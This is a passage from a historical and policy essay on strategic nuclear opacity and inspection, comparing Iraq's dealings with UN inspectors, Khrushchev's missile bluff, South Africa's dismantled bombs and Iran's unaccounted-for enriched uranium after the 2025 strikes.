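Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. It let them back in November 2002, when the United States was threatening war and the Security Council had demanded unrestricted access in Resolution 1441. UNSCOM's successor, under Hans Blix, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites by March 18, 2003. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq started to destroy, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The invasion began on March 20. Duelfer's team found no such stocks either. American forces recovered thousands of chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, but these were left over from the 1980s.

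### A bluff against Iran

Saddam had reasons to want his enemies to fear his weapons. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's ground offensives in the war of 1980 to 1988, and that missile attacks on Tehran had helped force Iran to accept a ceasefire. He also thought his weapons had kept American forces from marching on Baghdad in 1991. He used chemical weapons at home as well, in March 1991, when his helicopters dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on Shi'a rebels in southern Iraq, though most probably failed to work.

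The Duelfer report argues that Saddam tried to disarm enough to escape sanctions while still appearing dangerous. One section proposes that weapons could deter whether they were "real or imagined", but the testimony in it is weaker than its heading suggests. Ali Hasan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, told interrogators that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, although he liked to say in private that most of war was deceiving. A former minister of higher education thought Saddam was too proud to admit in public that his programs had come to nothing, but said he never talked openly about bluffing. The report also states that Saddam believed the inspectors' inconclusive findings made Iran hesitate. None of this evidence describes an order or plan to keep Iran in doubt.

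The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study that the American military published in 2006 from captured records and interviews with Iraqi leaders, includes a more specific account, again from Ali Hasan al-Majid. He said that someone asked Saddam about the weapons at a meeting of the Revolutionary Command Council. Saddam answered that Iraq had none, but refused to remove all doubt because doing so might encourage Israel to attack. This is nearly a textbook statement of deterrence by doubt, except that the enemy is Israel and not Iran. However, the Duelfer report describes al-Majid as one of its least helpful prisoners, who talked colorfully and at length but revealed little. He may have been telling the truth, but it is uncomfortable that two of the main pieces of evidence for the theory depend on his memory.

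The best-known evidence comes from what Saddam told the FBI after his capture in December 2003. The agent George Piro conducted 20 formal interviews and at least five looser conversations with him, which Battle (2009) published in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*. The Spokesman-Review reported that in the conversation of June 11, 2004, Saddam told Piro that the threat from Iran was the major reason he had not let inspectors return. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react. According to CBS News, he also thought Iraq could survive another American strike. In 2009, newspapers presented these statements as a confession that he had been bluffing.

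Piro's notes, which summarize the interviews rather than transcribe them, do not quite contain that confession. A government may refuse to show an enemy where it is weak without wanting the enemy to think it has chemical weapons. In another passage, quoted by the Mail & Guardian, Saddam complained that inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage. A country with no secret weapons could make the same complaint about espionage and targeting. It is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring strict enough to catch cheating may also give an enemy the information it needs to attack. Battle notes that Saddam also called it a mistake to have destroyed weapons without UN supervision. This admission fits a bluff poorly, because he would have had less reason to regret the mistake if he had valued the resulting doubt.

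Saddam was also speaking as a prisoner who expected to die and cared a great deal about his place in Iraqi history. He had misjudged the Americans and lost his country, and he may well have preferred to be remembered as its defender against Iran.

Prewar Iraqi assessments do not suggest that fear of Iran was urgent enough to justify such a risk. The Duelfer report itself found that no Iraqi decision-maker had described Iran or Israel as an imminent threat between 1991 and 2003. The army's chief of staff thought Iran would have trouble launching a large surprise attack, because Iraq would see Iranian forces gathering. If Iraq was trying to deter Iran, it had limited success. In April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 missiles at an Iranian opposition group's base in Iraq.

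The bluff theory finds more support in what Saddam told his own army. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister responsible for arms production, recalled that Saddam used to tell his generals to concentrate on their jobs because he had something up his sleeve. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said the generals were surprised to hear in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and that morale fell quickly. Helfont distrusts such stories. Even if they are accurate, Saddam was trying to reassure officers who would have to fight, not to frighten Iran. Three months before the invasion, he told them the truth and ordered them to open everything to the inspectors. This does not rule out an earlier bluff, because he may have decided by then that satisfying Washington mattered more than worrying Tehran.

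*Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws heavily on the captured recordings, found no new evidence that Saddam was trying to deter regional rivals or domestic rebels. It concludes that Iraq hid its past from the governments punishing it because it feared further punishment.

### Protecting Saddam from the inspectors

Helfont's point that Iraq shielded the Special Security Organization for fear of a coup comes from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who uses it to explain Iraq's obstruction in the late 1990s. UNSCOM had good reason to search the organization's offices, because the organization had helped hide weapons. But a foreign government could also have learned from its files how Saddam protected himself and where he might be vulnerable to a coup or an air strike.

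Saddam's suspicions had a basis. Iraqi security broke up a CIA-backed coup plot in 1996, while UNSCOM was conducting some of its most intrusive searches. The Washington Post reported in January 1999 that the United States had gathered intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM. Koblentz writes that Iraq could listen to the inspectors' supposedly secure phone calls and had learned by early 1998 that they were cooperating with Israeli intelligence.

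Much of the supporting evidence concerns what officials actually hid. Two senior officers of the Special Security Organization told the Iraq Survey Group that its staff hid war plans, personnel lists and papers about Saddam's family from visiting UN teams. Another former officer said that documents about prisoners and human rights violations were hidden too. According to a former senior official, Saddam refused to let inspectors into a Ba'th Party headquarters in late 1998 because he believed they could pinpoint his location for American bombers. When inspectors arrived at one of his palaces, he left through the back gate.

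These statements also come from prisoners, some of whom had reason to prefer an innocent explanation for obstructing the UN. They are more convincing than the testimony about a bluff because several people in different jobs described specific instructions, and those instructions match the places where Iraq resisted most. Koblentz also uses interviews with former inspectors and captured recordings, including one of a meeting, probably in June 1996, where Saddam and his commanders discussed the inspections.

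Iraq had other secrets to protect. Huwaysh told his managers to hide records of illegal purchases of conventional arms from companies in Russia, Belarus and Yugoslavia. Iraqi leaders withheld the air force document partly because they feared that Iran would use it to sue them for reparations. The brigadier who had failed to hide it went to prison. So inspectors often correctly suspected concealment but misjudged what the Iraqis were hiding.

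Fear for Saddam's safety explains the confrontations over palaces and security offices after 1995 much better than it explains the lies of the early 1990s, when Iraq was using its security services to hide real weapons programs.

### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer's cheater's dilemma, in which neither admission nor denial would end the sanctions, is the most useful account of Iraq's earlier lies and much of what followed. Each admission proved that Iraq's previous declarations had been false and made other governments wonder what else it was hiding. Iraqi leaders argued about this at length, and Saddam taped many of the arguments.

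In August 1991, soon after the secret destruction, Saddam Hussein complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) is a recording from that February. The participants mostly discussed the biological program and tried to work out how Ekéus might interpret it.

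*Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes an exchange from May 1995, three months before Kamel defected. UNSCOM was asking about 17 tons of material connected with the biological program. Aziz favored admitting that the program had existed, because France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions but could not defend Iraq while so much material was unaccounted for. Kamel was willing to make some admissions but preferred not to disclose that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. Iraq had already destroyed them, so he proposed asking the specialists for a way to account for the 17 tons without mentioning warheads. Iraq's partial admission that July followed this approach closely.

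By November, Kamel was gone and the secret was out. Aziz told Saddam that everyone now knew Iraq had made 200 biological bombs, and that Iraq had to prove it had destroyed them. In 1998, shortly before the final break with the inspectors, Saddam told his colleagues he worried they might suspect him of still hiding chemical weapons and missiles, and assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

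These recordings are the most direct evidence in the dispute. The speakers did not know that Iraq would lose a war in 2003, and they were not trying to please an interrogator. Saddam could lie to his ministers, and in the Duelfer report's assessment he would have discussed anything really sensitive with as few people as possible. But the May 1995 discussion is hard to explain as a performance. The participants were looking for a way to settle the weapons issue, whereas a government that wanted to keep its enemies guessing would have discussed how much doubt to leave.

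Braut-Hegghammer's argument also covers Saddam's subordinates. The Belfer Center summarizes this part as a set of "principal-agent problems", in which a leader depends on subordinates who have their own interests and whom he cannot fully watch. Saddam could order full disclosure, but an official who obeyed might reveal something that infuriated him, and Iraqis had seen what happened to people who angered him.

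The orders about weapons records conflicted. In 1997 Huwaysh made his employees sign statements, on pain of death, that they had no documents about banned weapons, and scientists handed over whole rooms of paper. A year later, after the embarrassment at air force headquarters, Saddam set up a committee to purge records of past weapons programs from the military industries. An official who found an old file in his office could hardly know whether to surrender it or burn it. Burning it was often safer for him, but it destroyed evidence that might have helped Iraq prove it had disarmed.

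Other officials ignored the rules. Huwaysh said he had told his organization to avoid anything that might prolong the sanctions, but his subordinates said he told them that no amount of evidence would satisfy the UN. In 2000 he authorized the repair of two large mixers that inspectors had disabled. The National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that enforced the UN's restrictions, later destroyed equipment of this kind. Huwaysh's organization regarded the directorate as an obstacle and concealed some of its purchases from it. In satellite pictures or intercepted calls, this internal quarrel would have looked like a government hiding things from inspectors.

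*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts most of this account but argues that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will end the punishment, and the United States gave Iraq little reason to believe that. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's overthrow official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and on that view there was little point in putting up with inspectors. The study admits that this reasoning does not explain why he readmitted them in 2002, which he probably did because by then he feared an invasion.

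### Can all three be true?

The explanations for Iraq's concealment are largely compatible because they concern different years and decisions. In 1991 Saddam probably hoped to keep parts of his programs. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge work, at first thought the cover-ups were preparation for restarting it, but by 1993 he had concluded that little remained to preserve. From then on, Iraq was mostly concealing how much it had once had. Concern for Saddam's safety became more important after 1995, when the inspectors turned to his security services. By 1998 he had also lost hope that cooperation would bring relief from sanctions.

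Fear of Iran could have been part of this history without causing it. Saddam may have noticed that the UN's uncertainty worried the Iranians and been glad of it. But strategic opacity is a deliberate policy, and a leader who benefits from doubt has not necessarily decided to create it. Nobody has produced a document or recording in which Saddam makes that decision. He may still have made it, since the captured material is incomplete and he disliked sharing secrets. On present evidence, though, Iraq is a poor example of deterrence by doubt, and writers who use it as the standard example are relying on the least reliable part of the record.

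### How Washington read Iraq

American officials took the events of 1995 as proof that inspections did not work. Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's defection as a reminder that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made a similar point in December 2002. Both left out what Kamel had told his UN interviewers. According to a transcript discussed in Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*, he said Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War but had kept the engineering details. When Newsweek reported this shortly before the invasion, a CIA spokesman called the story "bogus".

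After the war, the CIA changed its view of its own performance. In a review begun in 2004, its analysts wrote that the revelations of 1995 had strengthened the West's belief that Iraq was an efficient deceiver and would admit things only after being caught. This belief was very hard to disprove, because any weapons inspectors found would show that Iraq had been lying, while a failure to find them could be taken as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. Iraq had earned much of this distrust, but the analysts had stopped treating an empty site as evidence that there might be nothing to find.

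Some people who had worked in Iraq were less alarmed. In 1997, shortly before leaving UNSCOM, Ekéus reported to the Security Council that "not much is unknown" about Iraq's remaining banned capabilities, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023). In January 2003, Blix judged that Iraq had on the whole cooperated rather well and noted that his inspectors' reports did not claim Iraq still had the weapons, according to MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003).

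Ordinary military precautions added to the confusion. Iraq kept moving air defense and other military equipment to protect it from cruise missiles, and moved more of it after President Bush called Iraq part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. Aziz told interrogators that the committee handling the inspections never imagined these movements would look suspicious. The Iraq Survey Group found that the movements made it difficult for Western intelligence to tell normal security measures from the concealment of weapons.

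Each government also drew conclusions from the other's confidence. Bush later recalled wondering why Saddam would risk a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no weapons. In Baghdad, Huwaysh wondered why Bush would make such threats without irrefutable information, and began to ask himself whether Saddam had hidden something after all. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Saddam knew that he had nothing and thought the Americans must know it too. He apparently did not consider that they might be sincerely mistaken.

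### Would proof have prevented the war?

How much doubt about Iraq's weapons contributed to the war depends partly on why the United States invaded, and historians disagree about that. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the country from Iraqi weapons and Iraq's links to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance while spreading liberal government.

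If the security school is right, convincing proof of disarmament should have removed much of the case for war. Debs and Monteiro's argument that the United States acted to prevent a suspected nuclear program belongs to this school. David Lake replied to them on Duck of Minerva that everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing banned weapons, so it was not really uncertain. He wanted an explanation of how they came to believe this, and of why Saddam did not give in when war was almost certain. His objection also suggests that evidence that would satisfy someone with an open mind may not be enough for someone who is already sure.

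Proof that Iraq had no banned weapons matters less in the hegemony school's account. In one version of its argument, the attacks of September 11, 2001 had damaged American authority and only winning a war could restore it, so even a very favorable peaceful settlement would not have been enough. Proof might still have made the war harder to start, because the administration had justified it to Congress, the British and the public largely by pointing to the weapons.

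Remarks by Bush and his advisers suggest that he decided early to remove Saddam. In February 2002 Bush speculated that Saddam might change if he thought the Americans would overthrow him. But in April he told an interviewer he had made up his mind that Saddam needed to go. In July Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, told the diplomat Richard Haass not to waste his breath arguing about Iraq because the president had decided. In March 2003 Bush said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left the country. *Sanctions with Inspectors* concludes from this record that Saddam could have done nothing to avoid an invasion.

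That conclusion is plausible for the last few months but probably too strong for the whole period. The remarks show that Bush wanted Saddam gone, and both schools can explain why. But because Bush made all of the remarks while believing that Iraq had banned weapons, they cannot show what he would have done if inspectors had certified in 2001 that it had none. The historian Melvyn Leffler found that the administration never settled whether its threats were meant to eliminate the weapons or the regime. If Bush had not clearly chosen between these aims, it is hard to be confident about which he would have put first.

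Even if inspectors had proved that Iraq had no weapons, searching buildings could not have shown what Saddam would do later, which also worried Washington. Many of his former lieutenants believed that he meant to restart his weapons programs once the sanctions ended. His secretary said that Saddam had told scientists in 1991 to preserve their plans in their minds. The Duelfer report relied heavily on such testimony and found no written plan. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear scientist, expected the programs to resume but had never heard Saddam say so explicitly. Huwaysh wrote that Saddam had told officials several times that Iraq did not intend to resume them, provided the Security Council kept its own promises.

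Iraq's best opportunity to account for its weapons came in the summer of 1991, when it could have let UNSCOM watch it destroy them. This would have exposed its first declarations as false, but it would also have given inspectors a count of what was destroyed. By 2002 the weapons and many of the records no longer existed, and the officials who remembered them had a history of lying. Even if Iraq gave inspectors full access, it could not account for everything it had once made.

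## Other cases: the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iran

Israel and Iraq differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Three more cases help a little. The Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missiles it had not built. South Africa secretly built nuclear bombs and took them apart. Unlike Iraq, it then convinced inspectors that its weapons were gone. Iran let inspectors measure its uranium for years, until a war interrupted the measurements.

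### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent. Many people in the West doubted the claim. On October 4 a rocket of the same type, the R-7, put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Amateur radio operators around the world could confirm for themselves that it was there by picking up its signal.

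Sputnik was an open display, but it proved less than many people assumed. It showed that the Soviets had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States, but not how many rockets they had, or whether they could aim a warhead accurately and get it through the atmosphere intact. The dummy warhead in the August test had broken up on the way down.

In November 1959 Khrushchev told Soviet journalists that one factory he had visited had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, and he liked to say that the country was turning out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, recalled asking him how he could say this when they had only two or three. Khrushchev replied that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it. Sergei told the story decades afterward, but it fits the small number of missiles the Soviets deployed. The R-7 was huge and took many hours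 to prepare for launch, so they built very few sites for it and waited for a better missile.

American estimates of Soviet ICBM numbers were far too high for almost four years. In December 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to 10 ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest, 100 about a year after the first ones, and 500 a year or two after that. In February 1960 they predicted 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. When that date arrived they put the number at 50 to 100, and in September 1961 they cut it to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets actually had only four operational launch pads, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and perhaps two more at their test range in Kazakhstan that they could have used in a war.

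The usual comparison for that autumn is 4 Soviet ICBMs to about 40 American ones. The American figure is about right for September, when the Air Force was opening new Atlas missile bases every few weeks, but it leaves out the Polaris missiles the Navy already had at sea. America's real lead was therefore greater than ten to one.

The Americans arrived at their inflated estimates of Soviet missile numbers largely on their own, although Khrushchev's claims made them easier to believe. The first alarming estimate came two years before he boasted about the 250 rockets. Analysts had worked mainly from what Soviet industry could produce if the government wanted missiles badly enough, and they assumed that it did. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the money for new missiles, tended to give the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones.

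American secrecy made the error harder to correct. U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 to 1960 and found no ICBM bases apart from the test range. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but the planes had missed much of the country, and he did not want to reveal the flights to win an argument at home. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. Photographs from the first spy satellites largely settled the question in the summer of 1961. That October, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard.

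Khrushchev's bluff probably sped up the American missile build-up, but it does not explain its size. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs on land and 656 missiles on submarines, and most of this build-up came after Washington learned the truth. Eisenhower had also begun both of the main missile programs before Kennedy took office. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the Soviets could have expanded their small force quickly, and that he had to order missiles years before knowing whether they would. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He had other reasons for saying this, since Air Force generals had wanted many more missiles than he gave them.

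Khrushchev gained little from his bluff about Soviet missiles. In 1958 he demanded that the Western powers leave Berlin, but they stayed. After the Americans announced that they knew how weak he was, he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the ICBMs he did not have.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa came closer than Iraq to having a written policy of strategic opacity. The government began by studying nuclear explosives for mining and construction, and in the 1970s it drilled two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union spotted the site by satellite in 1977 and told the United States. Several governments protested, and South Africa called off its test preparations. It kept enriching uranium at a pilot plant near Pretoria, and by 1989 it had six bombs and parts for a seventh. They were simple fission weapons that fired one piece of uranium into another,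 not thermonuclear weapons, as some writers have called them.

Waldo Stumpf, who later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, described in the 1990s the strategy behind the country's nuclear weapons. At first the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had the capability. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell certain powers, such as the United States. If they still did not help, it would announce the weapons or test one underground. The plan depended on Western governments being so anxious to prevent a nuclear crisis that they would help a country they were otherwise shunning.

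South Africa therefore aimed this plan at its reluctant friends, much more than at the Cuban troops it was fighting in Angola. A handful of bombs would have been of little use against those troops anyway.

South Africa never got past the first stage, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. In the late 1980s, during heavy fighting in Angola, its arms agency built a shed over one of the old test shafts and checked that the shaft was still usable. Some people have suggested that foreign satellites detected this work and that it encouraged the great powers to settle the war. South African testimony cannot establish this, because the claim depends on what Washington and Moscow noticed and feared. Threatening to reveal a bomb could have brought heavier sanctions instead of help.

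F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ordered the bombs dismantled. Cuban forces were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and he wanted to bring South Africa out of isolation. Workers melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. In July 1991, with the work essentially complete, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not admit until March 1993 that South Africa had ever had the bombs.

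### How inspectors rebuilt the history

South Africa made some of the same mistakes as Iraq. It dismantled its weapons without outside witnesses, and officials shredded thousands of documents about the weapons before de Klerk's announcement. For more than a year, it let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examine its nuclear material without telling them about the bombs.

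But it had kept the uranium, which inspectors could weigh, and the enrichment plant's operating records, from which they could calculate how much the plant should have made. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of product with a lot of uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with very little. Ignoring losses, all the uranium-235 that goes in ends up in either the product or the tails. So if *F* is the mass of uranium fed into the plant, and *x*, *y* and *t* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails, then the mass of the product is *F*(*x* − *t*)/(*y* − *t*).

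The calculation is very sensitive to the concentration of uranium-235 in the tails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium and its product was 90% uranium-235. It would have made about 280 kilograms of product if the tails contained 0.46% uranium-235, but about 347 kilograms if they contained 0.40%. The difference of 67 kilograms is more than a South African bomb contained. A small error in the old records could therefore hide a weapon, or make it look as if one was missing.

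The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. Inspectors and plant staff used the operating records to reconstruct the plant's daily output, and inspectors checked the stored tails. The reconstruction was harder because the plant had often worked badly and had shut down for a long time after a chemical accident in 1979. The agency eventually concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. After de Klerk's announcement, its experts also visited the weapons workshops, interviewed former workers, and watched South Africa fill in the test shafts.

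This was not absolute proof, because "consistent with" allows a margin of error and no inspection can completely rule out a small hidden stock. Governments accepted the result because the physical evidence was good and South Africa had changed. It answered questions it could have avoided, let inspectors go almost anywhere they asked, and was about to hold its first democratic election. No powerful country was looking for a reason to invade it, either. Equally good records would have helped Iraq, though perhaps not enough to prevent the war.

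### Iran's uncounted uranium

Iran had more inspectors than most countries until June 2025, so outsiders know quite precisely what it used to have. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 60%. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the stock would be enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further. At 60%, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency's yardstick is 25 kilograms for each weapon.

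Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had pulled out all its inspectors for their safety.

The agency has repeated the figure of 440.9 kilograms ever since because it has nothing newer. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) noted that the agency's September 2026 report still used the June 2025 date. The decimal point can suggest more certainty than the agency has, since it says it has no information about the present size, composition or whereabouts of the stock. It knows even less about Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because in February 2021 Iran stopped letting it into the workshops that make them.

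Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in November 2025 that the 60% uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it until conditions allowed, according to Iran International's *60% uranium lies under rubble, no plan to retrieve it* (2025). The agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. But Sayeh's *Iran threatens nuclear weaponization ambitions* (2025) recounts that on the day the bombing began, Iran told the agency it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, which could mean that it moved some. In early 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored much of the material, but could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

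Iran also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026 stating that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

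Inspectors regained some access and then lost it again. Iran suspended cooperation by law on July 2, 2025, but let inspectors return to the Bushehr power plant in August. In September Araghchi and Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all the declared sites. Iran ended this agreement on November 20, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), issued on February 27, records that inspectors had by then visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but had not entered any of the damaged ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, two days after Grossi attended American-Iranian talks in Geneva, and inspections stopped again.

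In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum setting out principles for ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The parties seemed to disagree about what it meant for inspectors. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that Grossi announced it gave them access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans. Inspectors went to Bushehr in June and September, but not to the bombed sites.

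By September the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again. In one week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*. The board voted 23 to 3 on September 9 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any penalty. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, writes that Grossi asked the council in October for immediate access, and that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

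### Policy or by-product?

Iranian officials say that the bombing caused the uncertainty. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed the loss of access on American and Israeli "aggressive actions" (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the board that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). He also argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

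They have a point about how the uncertainty started. The agency withdrew its own inspectors, and it canceled the first visit to the new enrichment plant because of the attack. Iran also has some reason to cite the danger, because the sites have been bombed twice. The four Western governments replied in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency itself sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away now. But one of those governments took part in the bombing, and "nuclear safety" does not cover the risk of another air raid.

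The paperwork is better evidence that at least part of the uncertainty is Iran's choice. Iran owes the agency a written report on the damaged facilities and the material in them, and has not supplied one. The agency also offered to examine the design of the new enrichment plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the site, but by June 2026 this had not happened. Rubble may make it hard to count the uranium again, but it does not prevent Iran from writing down what it knows or pointing to a place on a map.

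Iran has come close to admitting that it has some control over inspectors' access, because it has offered that access as part of a deal. The IAEA (2025) reported in September 2025 that a law Iran passed that year suspended cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, decided that certain conditions had been met. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

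None of this shows that Iran wants its enemies to fear a hidden bomb, though some Iranians have argued that it should. Israel National News quotes a television host who announced during the June 2025 war that Iran had adopted a policy of nuclear ambiguity, but he was not an official. Zimmt (2025) follows the debate in the Iranian press in *The Second Imposed War*, a study from an Israeli research institute. The journalist Nejad Mohammad Ali wanted Iran to stop cooperating with the agency and hide the extent of the damage, so that its enemies would worry that it was close to a bomb or already had one. He called transparency "intelligence suicide". The reformist newspaper Shargh warned that this could bring on another war. It cited Iraq, accepting the popular but doubtful account that Saddam chose ambiguity.

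These writers were debating whether Iran should adopt the policy, which suggests that the government had not clearly done so by July 2025. But Al-Monitor's *Why Iran is embracing nuclear ambiguity after war with Israel* (2025) found that official language was becoming more ambiguous that month. By the end of the year, Zimmt thought Tehran was limiting inspections and withholding information about what had survived in order to maintain ambiguity and buy time. Sayeh, an analyst at a Washington think tank that favors pressure on Iran, says the doubt about the uranium is calculated. Both infer Iran's purpose from its behavior, which has at least two other explanations.

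Bargaining is one of them, as Pezeshkian's offer suggests. The other is protection, since an accurate report on where the uranium is would also give an attacker a list of targets. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Saddam described the same trade-off between transparency and security to the FBI. Araghchi's remark about the rubble also fits badly with deterrence by doubt. A government that wanted others to suspect a secret bomb would be unwise to tell them it was leaving its uranium buried, unless it expected them not to believe it.

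Most likely, the bombing created the uncertainty and Iran has since chosen to prolong it, more clearly for bargaining and protection than for deterrence. A settlement could help distinguish these motives. If Iran received credible guarantees against attack and still refused to account for its uranium, deterrence would become a much better explanation. The June memorandum might have provided this test, but the fighting resumed before it could.

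For eight months nobody outside Iran could say where its enriched uranium was, but this doubt, whatever its purpose, did not protect Iran from the attack of February 2026. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), which studies Iran's behavior from October 2023 to January 2025, found that doubt about what Iran would do had similarly failed to protect it before the first attack. Iran could have made weapons-grade uranium within weeks, and its officials threatened to build a bomb if their enemies went too far. The article concludes that this ability invited an attack instead of deterring one. Missing uranium also gives an enemy a strong motive for preventive war but little reason to fear nuclear retaliation, because enriched uranium is not yet a weapon.

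### The cases side by side

| State | What it possessed | What it signaled | To whom | Who was misled | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, since the 1960s | Nuclear weapons from 1967; about 90 warheads by recent estimates | A promise not to "introduce" them, and no confirmation | Its enemies, the United States and its own public | American inspectors in the 1960s; since then hardly anyone, except about details | It kept the arsenal; conventional attacks continued |
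| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No known usable stocks after the destruction of 1991 | Denials, late admissions and obstruction | UN inspectors and the Security Council | The United States and others; possibly some Iraqi officers | Sanctions, then invasion |
| Soviet Union, 1957–1961 | A working ICBM, but only about four launchers | Boasts of mass production | The United States and its allies | American intelligence agencies, to different degrees, and the public | A large American build-up; exposure in 1961 |
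| South Africa, 1970s–1993 | Six fission bombs | Neither confirmation nor denial, with private disclosure planned for a crisis | Western governments | Many suspected a program, but not its exact size or its end | It dismantled the bombs, and inspectors accepted its account |
| Iran, since June 2025 | 440.9 kg of 60% uranium before the bombing; unknown now | Denial that it wants weapons; no account of its material | The IAEA, the United States and Israel | Unknown until someone can check | A second war in 2026; referral to the Security Council |

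Only Israel and South Africa fit the definition of strategic opacity reasonably well, and both had the weapons. The table contains no clear example of an unarmed state that deliberately used silence to look armed. Such a case would be the most interesting for the theory and the hardest to find.

A successful bluff would be hard to find because a bluff enters the historical record only when somebody discovers it. If a government later built what it had pretended to have, or quietly stopped pretending, historians may have no reason to suspect that it ever bluffed.

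Missing cases can badly distort the apparent success rate of strategic opacity. If 20 governments bluff about a weapon, rivals expose 5 of them and the other bluffs remain unknown, every known bluff will be a failure, although 15 of the 20 worked. For real weapons, the bias can instead make concealment look more successful than it was. A state that hides a capability until it is safe from attack may eventually admit to it or let it leak, while one that gives up early may leave no trace. Nobody knows how many cases are missing, so no correction is possible.

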